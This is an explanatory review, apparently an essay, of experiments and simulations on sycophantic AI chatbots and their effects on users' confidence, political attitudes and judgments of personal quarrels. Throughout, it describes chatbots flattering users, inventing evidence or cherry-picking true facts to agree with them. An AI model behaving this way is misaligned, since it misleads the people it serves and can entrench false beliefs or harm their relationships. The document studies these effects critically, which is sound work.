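| Rule-disconfirming | Fit the rule but broke the guess (2-8-14 for "goes up by two") | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instructions about numbers, but told to validate the person enthusiastically | 11.8% | No more than +9.5 |
| Rule-confirming | Fit both the rule and the guess (8-10-12) | 8.4% | +9.5 |
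| Default | No instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. They also did better than people whose chatbot was meant to contradict them. This may be because 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "evenly spaced" and "increasing", while a random set such as 14-2-40 rules out all three.

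The agreeable version was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct, while the rule-confirming version was instructed only about which numbers to show. The rule-confirming version raised confidence the most of the five, so enthusiastic validation raised confidence no more on average than showing people numbers that fit their guess. Participants rated how likely their guess was to be correct, so the ratings measure confidence in its correctness rather than its clarity.

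Some of the other comparisons are weaker. The difference in discovery between the rule-confirming and rule-disconfirming versions could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot inflated confidence about as much as the rule-confirming one, but they counted any difference smaller than 11.3 points as equivalent, which is more than confidence rose with either version. More people also dropped out before the final rating with the random version (16.1%) than with the rule-confirming one (1.8%), so the remaining groups may have differed.

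The large falls in confidence are also hard to interpret. With the rule-disconfirming chatbot, people who failed to find the rule lost 15.8 points on average and the whole group lost 20.6, which implies that those who found it lost roughly 50. Losing confidence was part of getting closer to the answer in this task, but the people who found the rule don't seem to have known they were right. They may have had little faith in a rule they had just thought of, or some may have rated the earlier guess that the new numbers had ruled out.

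The task in Batista and Griffiths's study took about five minutes, and participants had no stake in the answer. They note that deep-seated political and social beliefs could be harder to shift, but chatbots may also be even more reluctant to contradict people about them.

### Would it help to know about the sycophancy?

If people go wrong because they mistake selected evidence for a fair sample, warning them should help, and so should stopping chatbots from making things up. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tried both remedies in a computer simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain why some people came to believe outlandish things after long conversations with a chatbot.

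The simulated user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe, which is true in the simulation. In each round, the user says "safe" or "dangerous", with probability equal to their current confidence in each. The chatbot then receives two new pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise points the other way. In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one of the two at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The user then updates their belief perfectly.

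Each report is weak evidence, multiplying the odds by 1.5. A user who trusts the chatbot will therefore be 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous after hearing 12 more reports for that claim than against it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often this happened within 100 rounds.

| | User assumes that the chatbot is impartial | User suspects sycophancy and estimates how much there is |
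| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot may invent evidence | False certainty rises with sycophancy and reaches 50% of conversations when every reply is sycophantic | Much rarer, but above the impartial level when 10 to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
| Chatbot reports only true evidence | Less common than with invented evidence, but still rises with sycophancy | Rare, but above the impartial level when at least 20% of replies are sycophantic |

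Everyone ends up convinced of something, but half of them are wrong, because a chatbot that always agrees with the user gives them no information about vaccines.

True evidence can mislead users when a chatbot selects it to agree with them. When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot reports something alarming 40% of the time. A chatbot that picks the more agreeable of two true headlines can report something alarming 64% of the time, because only one of the two has to be alarming. Once users lean toward the false belief and voice it in most rounds, the headlines they hear tend to push them further toward it. Fact-checking each reply would not catch this, because every headline is accurate.

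Users who suspect sycophancy watch for a chatbot whose reports keep matching whatever they have just said. If they see that pattern, they infer that the chatbot is unreliable and largely ignore it. This works well against a chatbot that nearly always panders. When only some replies are sycophantic, the chatbot is still worth listening to, but users can't tell which reports to discard. Cherry-picked facts are harder to detect than fabrications, and Chandra and colleagues found that the factual chatbot caused false certainty in these wary users more often than the one that made things up.

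The danger to wary users is small, though. People with well-calibrated beliefs are wrong about once in a hundred times when they are 99% sure. So a perfect reasoner who starts at 50% and understands how the chatbot might behave can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The figure rises to 50% for trusting users, so knowing about sycophancy is a strong protection in the simulation. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a tiny increase would affect many people when a billion use chatbots.

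The trusting user is "ideal" only in how they update their beliefs. They start with a false assumption about their source and never revise it, though a real person might after fifty replies in a row that took their side. The simulated user also has no other source of information, discusses one question for 100 rounds, and knows exactly how much weight to give each headline. Real people can ask a doctor or lose interest, but they also reason less well, and a warning may help them less. Chandra and colleagues mention two users who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

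Every reply in the simulation is a piece of evidence, as in Batista and Griffiths' model. Both show that selected evidence could be enough to make people overconfident, but because neither includes agreement without evidence, they can't rule out that such agreement also has an effect.

### Agreement with and without facts

Rathje and colleagues tested whether agreement or one-sided evidence raises confidence in the third experiment in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to PsyPost, 1,183 people had a political conversation with GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The chatbot either agreed with them or challenged them, with or without giving facts about the issue.

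When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the challenging one. When the chatbots gave no facts, Iyer reports no difference between the two groups. Rathje and colleagues, in their abstract, also attribute the effect on certainty to one-sided facts. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

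Taken at face value, this means that people's beliefs change because of the information a chatbot gives them, although its agreement is what makes them like it. This would also help explain why people don't notice the influence, since someone who leaves a chat with two new statistics about gun deaths will feel informed rather than flattered.

The result is less decisive than it sounds. In the first experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot and people who used the challenging one ended up about 5 points apart in extremity. If chatbots that agreed or challenged without giving facts had produced a 1-point gap, a study with fewer than 300 people in each group could easily have missed it. To show that facts made the difference, the researchers would need to test whether the gap with facts was reliably larger than the gap without them.

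Comparing an agreeing chatbot with a challenging one can also hide a change that both produce. Suppose supporters of universal healthcare become 2 points more certain after hearing "You're right", and other supporters become 2 points more certain after hearing "Are you sure?" and defending their view for five minutes. The two groups wouldn't differ, but agreement would still have had an effect. Comparing each group that used a fact-free chatbot with the group that talked about pets would reveal this.

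The experiment also had no chatbot that gave one-sided facts without taking a side, so it can't show whether such facts have an effect on their own or only alongside agreement. The closest to one is the rule-confirming chatbot in the number puzzle, where confidence did rise. But evidence may have to be very one-sided to push people further the way they already lean. The default chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* argued mostly for the user's leaning, and people's choices still moved the other way.

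### Does it matter how the chatbot puts it?

Replies with facts tend to sound more authoritative, so facts might persuade people partly through tone. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the amount of detail and the tone separately. They showed 304 Americans factual claims and debatable opinions. Participants rated each from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), read an AI-written reply, and could then change their rating.

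Low-detail replies contained one source and one key fact, while high-detail replies contained at least two of each, plus statistics. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the replies in a hesitant tone ("I'm not sure") or an emphatic one ("Undoubtedly") without changing the content, and kept a plain version of each.

More detailed replies moved people 3.7 points further toward the AI's position. Tone mattered at least as much. Compared with hesitant replies, plain ones moved people 5.8 points further and emphatic ones 3.4. Plain replies also made people more likely to switch sides than hesitant ones did, while emphatic replies had no reliable effect on switching. Emphatic replies therefore don't seem to have an advantage over plain ones.

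In the same study, the AI took the participant's side in about 57% of trials. Participants became more convinced of their view in about half of those trials, or 29% of all trials. When the AI disagreed, participants changed sides about half the time and softened their view in another fifth of cases. People with weak initial beliefs moved the most.

Even the most basic reply in this study included a fact and a source, so the study doesn't show the effect of agreement alone. The estimates for detail and tone combine replies that agreed with people and those that disagreed, and extra facts may have helped persuade opponents more than they reassured supporters, who had less room to move on the scale. The single slider measured certainty for the factual claims but only strength of agreement for the opinions.

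Compliments can make agreement less credible. In Sun and Wang's experiment, 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either shifted its position to match theirs or kept a balanced one. When the chatbot was complimentary, people rated it as less authentic if it shifted to their view than if it stayed balanced (3.55 compared with 4.03 out of 7). One participant compared the chatbot that both praised and agreed to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. When the tone was neutral, people rated the chatbot that shifted as more authentic than the balanced one (4.09 compared with 3.71). Perceived authenticity was linked to trust.

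In terms of the worked example, effusive praise shows people that they are talking to a sycophant, while matter-of-fact agreement is easier to mistake for a candid friend's. People were also less irritated by the chatbots that adapted and searched less for flaws, so they may have examined what they heard less carefully. However, the difference in authenticity was small and only just significant (p = 0.033).

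Neither agreement nor compliments significantly changed people's attitudes to driverless cars, and most people's attitudes shifted by at most one point. This is limited support for the view that agreement alone does little, because the test compared average attitudes, which can hide shifts in opposite directions, and the study didn't measure certainty.

### What this leaves for bare agreement

There is little evidence so far that an AI can harden a political belief just by saying "you're right". The only experiment that separated agreement from facts found that agreement alone had no effect on extremity, and the number puzzle shows that confidence can rise when a chatbot merely supplies examples that fit the user's guess. If this holds up, removing a chatbot's compliments would make it less enjoyable but not much less one-sided. It might even become more persuasive, given how people reacted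 to the chatbot that agreed in a neutral tone.

Yet agreement without arguments can raise certainty when it comes from people. The undergraduates who heard that most students shared their opinion of a university policy became more certain of it. One explanation is that those students, unlike a sycophant, could have disagreed. Another is that the policy was new. Someone with a view on abortion already knows that millions of people agree with them and millions don't, so further agreement adds little certainty, while a statistic they haven't heard might add more.

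The effect of one-sided facts may also last longer than the effect of approval, because people can recall a statistic a month later and use it to answer an objection, which they can't do with "you're right". This is a reason to expect one-sided facts to harden beliefs more than validation does, but these experiments measured people's views only during or soon after the chat.

Agreement alone could matter more on questions where the chatbot has few facts to supply. If someone asks whether they were right to walk out of their sister's wedding, the chatbot may have little to offer besides its opinion.

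## What does validation do to judgments about other people?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel supplies nearly all the facts. They mostly want to know whether they were wrong and whether they owe an apology. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on AI answers to such questions, with 2,405 Americans in total. People the AI validated felt much more in the right than people whose conduct it criticised, and were somewhat less willing to make up with the other person.

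### Three experiments on being in the right

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. In each case, the forum had ruled against the original writer, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants, who didn't know about the ruling, read a single reply that either affirmed what "they" had done or said it was wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and rated how much they were in the right and how willing they would be to apologise, take steps to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

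In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-round chat with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. To help people recall a conflict, Cheng and colleagues showed them four common examples. They aimed for ambiguous cases, where people's views could still change, and for fairly low stakes, to avoid causing distress. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

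| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Written dilemma, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

*Sycophantic group compared with non-sycophantic group, in points on scales from 1 to 7, from Cheng and colleagues.*

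The live chat is the most realistic of the three, and its effects are the smallest but not trivial. The published confidence intervals imply effects of roughly 0.6 SD on feeling in the right and 0.25 SD on willingness to repair. The first is much larger than the effects in the political experiments.

In all three experiments, validation changed people's willingness to repair the relationship less than it changed how right they felt. This makes sense because people also apologise for reasons other than guilt. Someone who thinks they were right to leave a party early can still apologise to the host because they want to be invited again.

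Ratings of willingness measure only intentions. The letters participants wrote to the other person come a little closer to behaviour, although nobody had to send one or deal with the reply. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of people in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault in their letter, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

### A changed verdict or a firmer one?

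Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the advice can leave people "more convinced that they're right". But people rated how right or wrong they had been, so the scale measured their attitude to their own conduct, not their certainty about it.

Attitude and certainty are easy to confuse here because the attitude is about being right. On a junk food tax, "I support it" and "I'm sure that supporting it is correct" are clearly different statements, but after a quarrel, "I was right" can express either one. A second question asking how certain people were of the rating they had just given would have separated the two. The experiments didn't include one, so they show that a chatbot's verdict can change people's judgment of a conflict, but not whether it also makes them surer of a judgment they already had.

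It is also unclear how many people in the live chats were in the wrong. In the written dilemmas, the forum's ruling gives some reason to think the "user" was. The real conflicts had no such ruling, and the chatbot was given only one side. Some participants had probably behaved well, and for them the sycophantic chatbot gave the better answer. Someone who always apologises to a bullying brother, for example, may be better off apologising a little less readily. The results are worrying mainly because the sycophantic chatbot would also have reassured people who had behaved badly, such as the brother.

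### A neutral tone and an AI label gave no protection

The first experiment also varied the reply's tone. Half the participants read a warm, informal, human-sounding version and half read a machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it didn't significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either.

Tone did affect trust slightly. Sycophantic replies raised people's belief in the AI's integrity, but less so when the replies were also warm, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Sun and Wang's study on driverless cars similarly found that compliments made an agreeing chatbot seem less authentic. There was no clear sign in either study that lower credibility weakened the chatbot's influence on what people thought.

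In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that another person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. In fact, an AI had written all the replies. Participants told that a person had written the reply rated it 0.64 points higher in quality, trusted its author's integrity 1.09 points more and said they would be more likely to come back for advice. But the label had no significant effect on how right participants felt or on their willingness to repair.

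So people can think less of an AI adviser than a human one and still be moved by it about as much. This bears on whether a chatbot counts as "others". For a verdict on a quarrel, it seems to work roughly as well as an anonymous person. But with about 200 people in each combination of reply and label, the experiment could have missed a difference of perhaps half a point. The human adviser was also anonymous, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot's approval counts for as much as a friend's.

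The effects also held when Cheng and colleagues accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. In the first experiment, people with more positive attitudes to AI responded somewhat more strongly, but others showed the effect too.

### Did validation raise the ratings, or did criticism lower them?

The main weakness of these experiments is the comparison group, whose non-sycophantic replies disapproved of what the user had done instead of only withholding approval. The difference between the groups therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from validation and how much came from disapproval. The political experiments have the same problem because they compared agreeing chatbots with challenging ones.

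Cheng and colleagues give each gap between the groups both in points and as a percentage of the comparison group's rating, which is enough to estimate each group's average rating. In the three experiments, the average rating for being in the right was about 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 after validation, and about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2 after criticism. The validated groups' ratings were nearly the same each time, so the effect shrank from one experiment to the next almost entirely because the criticised groups rated themselves higher.

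Criticism may explain much of the difference between the two chatbots' effects, and it may have had less influence when people were defending their own conduct instead of a stranger's. But people probably also start out more favourable to themselves in a real quarrel than in an imaginary one, and nobody knows what either group would have said without a chatbot's reply. For example, a participant who would have given 4.7 for their own conflict might have gone up to 5.2 with one chatbot and down to 4.2 with the other.

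Studies with a different design conflict on whether validation or disagreement matters more. At the University of Michigan, Atamer, Pinto and colleagues studied 482 people and found that an AI's agreement raised their confidence in a choice, while its disagreement did not significantly lower it but did worsen their opinion of the AI. If people respond the same way to AI feedback about their quarrels, most of the gap in the experiments on conflicts would come from validation. The political experiments fit this explanation only partly, because people thought the challenging chatbots were biased but still shifted their views after talking to them.

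A much smaller study, in which 31 people discussed three moral dilemmas with an AI, did use a neutral baseline. Sycophantic replies left people more confident in their decisions and less open-minded than neutral replies did. The participants felt supported but found the conversations unproductive.

The best evidence for the objection comes from a larger project, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In its three-week study of personal advice, people who used a sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their perspective than people who used a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used a neutral one. We would expect this if challenge lowers certainty and validation adds little, though the result doesn't rule out a small difference between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots.

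### No extra blame for the other person

Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot as the comparison because affirming someone and challenging them may each have an effect. Even replies that take no side can come across as approval, so after GPT-4o wrote a reply with no instruction to take a side, a second pass removed any validating language. To check that this worked, the researchers used another language model and asked participants how the chatbot had come across.

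The researchers used this comparison in an experiment with 1,099 people on conflict scenarios, and registered the test in advance. After a single conversation, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more or make less effort to see that person's side. The researchers ran the test because they suspected that resentment toward the other person might explain why sycophantic chatbots left people less satisfied with their social lives in the three-week study.

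The result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues outright, since the two teams asked different questions. A man who skipped his brother's birthday to finish a project may come away surer that he had a good reason and less inclined to apologise, without thinking any worse of his brother for being hurt.

The null result rules out a large effect on blame. A two-group study of this size would usually detect a difference of about 0.17 SD, so it would almost certainly have detected one close to the 0.6 SD difference in how right users felt in the live chats. It could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 SD. The neutral chatbot may also have given users some validation. Even without the phrase "that's completely understandable", a reply can take the user's account of the quarrel for granted. If the neutral replies did this, both groups got some validation and the comparison understates the effect.

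Stanford (2026) summarised the experiments by Cheng and colleagues as showing that users became "less empathetic" as well as more convinced they were right. The experiments mainly measured willingness to repair the conflict, which is not the same as empathy. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, and they suggest that this focuses users on themselves. But the comparison group is a problem here too, because a reply that tells someone they were wrong can hardly avoid mentioning the person they wronged. Part of the difference may therefore come from the criticism.

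Criticism probably isn't the whole explanation. In the three-week study, the sycophantic chatbot's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others than the neutral chatbot's. Sycophantic chatbots do seem to leave the other person out, but the 1,099-person experiment casts doubt on whether one such conversation is enough to make the user do the same.

### Friends come to seem like harder work

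Validation might affect relationships without changing anyone's opinion of a quarrel. Someone who has already talked the quarrel through with a sympathetic chatbot may see less reason to discuss it with a friend, who might have reminded them that they did the same thing to the other person last year.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the first part of this with 592 people. Each described a personal situation they wanted advice on and named the person they would normally go to, such as a friend, partner or relative. They then discussed the situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Afterwards they predicted how a conversation with the person they had named would go.

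People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already discussed the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small. With d = 0.18, a random person from the sycophantic group would expect to need more effort than a random person from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference. The effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative (0.21 and 0.29) than in the whole sample, so a romantic partner may be harder to replace. How close people felt to their confidant made no significant difference.

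Two other experiments in the same project help to explain this. In one, 228 people said what they would want from a conversation about their situation. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. In the other, 391 people talked to one of the chatbots and rated what they had received. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on reassurance (d = 0.73) and understanding (d = 0.54), the two things people in the first experiment had wanted more from someone close to them. It also scored higher on giving people confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39), but not on information.

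The rating for confidence and clarity is the closest these two experiments come to measuring certainty, and it rose relative to a neutral comparison. But people were rating the support they had received, and being confident about the next step is different from being certain that one was right. Someone can know what to say to their sister after an argument and still suspect that the argument was their own fault.

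The feeling of having talked enough may be the more important result for hardening. A belief about a quarrel can last a long time if nobody questions it, and friends and relatives are the most likely to question it. If validation makes people talk to them less, it could protect a one-sided account without making anyone more certain of it. The experiment can't show that this happens, because it recorded what people expected and not whether they later had those conversations.

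People who can choose between chatbots also tend to choose the one that makes this more likely. In another experiment, 500 people had short chats with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people frequently called the flattering chatbot objective, but they had nothing to compare it with. Seeing the alternatives side by side may make flattery easier to recognise, though most people still chose the sycophantic chatbot.

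### From feeling correct to wanting to win

How greater certainty affects quarrels may depend on whether people become clearer about what they think or surer that they are right. In one study, 258 students gave their opinion of a tax on junk food and rated how clear they were about that opinion and how sure they were that it was the correct one. They then chose opening messages to send to a student who supposedly disagreed. Some messages announced that the sender meant to win, and others proposed looking for common ground or asked about the other person's reasons. Students who were surer that their opinion was correct chose more of the combative messages, but how clear they were about it made no significant difference.

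To change how correct people felt, researchers in a later experiment told 110 Americans that either 86% or 14% of the public supported the tax. Those who thought they were in the majority felt more correct than those who thought they were in the minority, and said they would push their own view harder in an argument (4.90 compared with 4.44 out of 7). They also felt clearer about what they thought, but clarity was unrelated to how hard they said they would push.

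The same data suggest that correctness accounted for about a third of the extra pushing. Being in the majority raised correctness by 0.44 points, and each additional point of correctness was associated with 0.33 points more pushing. Multiplying the two gives about 0.15 points of the total 0.46-point rise in pushing. The rest may have come from another effect of being in the majority, such as a sense of having backup, or from noise in a small sample.

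A chatbot usually agrees with the user without saying how many other people do, so it matters whether feeling correct makes people combative even when nobody mentions a majority. One experiment with 85 people tested this by asking some of them to agree that they were "sometimes" certain their view was correct, and others that they were "always" certain. The "sometimes" statement is easier to accept, and accepting it was meant to make people see themselves as more certain. The "sometimes" group sent somewhat more combative messages, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.096).

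Anger may be part of the explanation. Researchers told 352 students that either 89% or 21% of their fellow students shared their view of a new ID card policy, then showed them the profile of a student who disagreed. Those told they were in the majority were angrier at that student, but average anger was low in both groups (1.89 versus 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 7). They were no keener to confront the student. However, a disagreement over an ID card policy is a milder provocation than a sister who has stopped answering messages.

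Together, these findings suggest how a chatbot could make a quarrel worse. Its agreement could make the user surer that their view is correct, and therefore angrier and more set on winning, so that they write a harsher message or don't apologise. Each step has some support, but from different situations. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts and measured how right people felt about their conduct, without separating clarity from correctness. The studies of anger and combativeness involved strangers and policy issues, and mostly relied on telling participants what the majority thought. These participants weren't at risk of losing a friend, which is a strong reason to give way even when someone feels entirely in the right.

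Validation could also soften people's judgments of others. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which feeling understood by another person made people more willing to admit that they might be wrong, though the three-week study found no such gain from a sycophantic chatbot. A sympathetic chat might also calm a furious user enough to write a kinder message.

No published chatbot study appears to have tested whether a chatbot's agreement makes people surer they are right, whether that makes them angrier, and whether the anger changes what they do. The letters come closest because they record behaviour, and half of the people in the sycophantic condition neither apologised nor admitted fault. To find out why, researchers would have to ask the letter-writers how sure they were that they were right and how angry they felt, and include a group whose chatbot neither sided with them nor criticised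 them.

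## How long do the effects last, and do they build up with repeated use?

Someone may leave a chat convinced that they were right to skip their brother's birthday, then feel much less sure by the weekend. The chat would have made them more certain for a while without hardening the belief. But many people go back to the chatbot every few days, and small increases in certainty might add up even if each would soon fade by itself.

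There appears to be no published experiment in which a chatbot validated people's views in a single conversation and researchers measured their certainty days or weeks later. The closest evidence on single conversations comes from studies in which the chatbot tried to change people's minds. One team studied repeated use by having people talk to an agreeing chatbot for three weeks.

### How quickly persuasion wears off

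The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments, people discussed a UK policy with an AI or a human, such as a champion debater, who argued for a set position. After 5 to 10 months (median 10), 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. Right after the conversation, the AI had moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points compared with a non-political chat. At the follow-up, 1.9 points remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

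In a fourth experiment, the AI got people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. When the researchers gave them another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they donated.

More of the effect remains after shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on political opinions was still present after a month.

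The two results suggest that most of the fading happens early. If about 39% of the effect survived each month, less than 0.01% would be left after ten months, instead of 14%. The studies used different models, issues and participants, so the comparison is rough.

How long the effect lasts probably also depends on the subject. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of spoken conversations about which party people would vote for. A week later, the effect was only 0.8%. Party loyalties may recover faster than opinions on a single policy.

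The sycophantic chatbot in the gun control experiment raised certainty by about 4 points. If this increase faded at the same rate as the effects of persuasion, about 1.6 points would remain after one month and 0.6 after ten months.

### Would validation fade faster or slower?

There are two reasons to expect the effects of validation to last longer than those of persuasion. A person who has just changed their mind about a tax still has the same friends and reads the same news, which may pull them back to their old view, whereas a person who hears that they were right all along has no old view to return to. The person who was validated will probably also repeat their view to others, and repetition tends to make people clearer about what they think.

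But validation may also give people less to remember, because a reply like "That makes complete sense" contains no checkable claims. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and versions that made more claims changed people's views more.

People may also think less carefully about messages that agree with them, since they have little reason to look for flaws. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that attitude changes tend to be less persistent when people evaluate the arguments less thoroughly. They therefore wondered whether the AI's effects would fade faster than those of human persuaders, because its long, rapid messages left people less opportunity to think of objections. The AI's effects didn't fade faster, so careful evaluation may matter less than the theory suggests.

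Measuring how long the effect of validation lasts is harder than measuring persuasion, because people tend to keep their opinions even without being validated. Suppose someone's certainty rises from 70 to 74 during a chat and is 72 a month later. If people who never had the chat also drifted from 70 to 72 that month, none of the chat's effect has survived, even though half the increase remains.

### Does certainty keep an attitude stable?

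Even if the added certainty lasted, it might not stop people from changing their minds. The evidence is mixed on whether people who are more certain have more stable attitudes. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) cites a 1996 study by the psychologist John Bassili as evidence for the link, but also cites a later study that didn't find it.

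They argue that the link depends on ambivalence, or having both positive and negative reactions to the same thing. They tested this with a telephone survey that asked Florida voters in early 1999, and again that June, whether they were pro-choice or pro-life. In the first interview, voters also rated how far they agreed that their views on abortion were "absolutely correct" and that they sometimes had mixed feelings and beliefs about the issue.

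Of the 418 people who answered both times, 75% gave the same answer. Among those with fairly unmixed feelings, each extra point of certainty on the five-point scale was associated with about 31% lower odds of changing their answer. Among those with very mixed feelings, certainty did not reliably predict whether they changed their answer. In three earlier studies of students, on organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, people who were certain but ambivalent changed more than those who were less certain.

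According to Luttrell and colleagues, this happens because an ambivalent person thinks of the good side on some days and the bad side on others, and certainty makes them trust whichever side they are thinking of.

An agreeing chatbot could have the same effect. Suppose a woman is torn about leaving her partner. On Monday she complains that he forgot her birthday, and the chatbot tells her she deserves better. On Thursday she describes how he looked after her when she was ill, and the chatbot tells her she is right to value his kindness. She may feel quite certain on both days, but of opposite conclusions. If the chatbot instead spent every conversation building the case against him, her feelings might become less mixed and her attitude more stable.

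The voters in the survey were already certain of their views, and some had probably thought about abortion for decades. Certainty that people build up over years may go with stable attitudes because of the thinking behind it, so the survey doesn't show that a chatbot would make an attitude more stable by raising certainty in ten minutes.

### How small effects could add up

An effect that fades can still build up if people renew it often enough. Suppose each chat about the same quarrel makes someone 4 points more certain, and half of their total gain fades before the next chat. They will be 4 points above their starting level after the first chat, 6 after the second and 7 after the third, but never more than 8.

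If the chats are closer together and 90% of the gain remains after each gap, the limit rises to 40 points. The actual limit would probably be lower, because each chat would add less as the person neared the top of the scale. Their certainty would still fall once the chats stopped. A daily user could therefore be very certain of a belief that hadn't hardened, because the certainty would depend on continued validation.

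These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated the real ones. The 2026 persuasion study lists the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* has some evidence on repetition within a single session, in which participants made ten decisions in a row. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the default chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings about as much in the first five decisions (0.18 SD) as in the last five (0.24 SD). But each decision was about something new, so agreement couldn't build up around one opinion.

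### Three weeks with an agreeing chatbot

The best evidence on repeated use comes from the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. They recruited Americans who matched the national population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. The researchers assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group that used no chatbot for the study.

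People in the three chatbot groups had 12 sessions, four a week, with at least seven turns of conversation in each. For each session, they chose one of 16 topics. The researchers had written the topics around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical validation could do some harm. Participants answered questions after each session, at the end of each week, and before and after the study. About 84% of the chatbot groups completed all 12 sessions.

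People's certainty about their perspective, which they rated after each session, stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. The sycophantic group's ratings were not significantly higher than the neutral group's.

This is evidence against the idea that regular validation makes people increasingly sure of themselves in general. It is weaker evidence about any particular belief, because the topic could change between sessions. If a participant discussed a friendship on Monday and their sleep on Wednesday, the second rating wouldn't show whether they had become surer about the friendship. The result may therefore not apply to someone who complains about their sister 12 times.

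The control group answered questions only at the beginning and end, so the session ratings also can't show whether all three chatbots raised certainty compared with not chatting.

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had little effect on other measures of self-regard. It did not significantly change people's intellectual humility (their willingness to accept that they might be wrong; d = 0.01) or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06). People who used it compared themselves more favourably with specific people in their lives than users of the neutral chatbot did, but the difference could have been due to chance (d = 0.11, p = 0.08).

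### What did change over the three weeks

Participants increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them, whether they used the neutral or the sycophantic version, but the feeling started stronger and grew faster with the sycophantic one. The chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions, so the increase can't have come from them learning more about each person. Participants may have got better at explaining themselves or grown fonder of a familiar chatbot.

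People's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early in the study and persisted, which looks more like a quick, lasting effect than one that kept growing. In a statistical analysis of possible explanations, feeling understood accounted for much of the difference, but greater certainty did not.

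People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judged their friends and relatives against a chatbot that understood them without effort. People felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers did not manipulate how understood people felt, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in satisfaction itself.

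Over three weeks, people in the study's sycophantic group spent about as much time with others as those in the neutral group (d = −0.03). This gives little support to the worry that sycophantic chatbots will lead people to talk less to friends who might disagree with them. People in the sycophantic group might still have stopped bringing up quarrels they had already settled with a chatbot's help.

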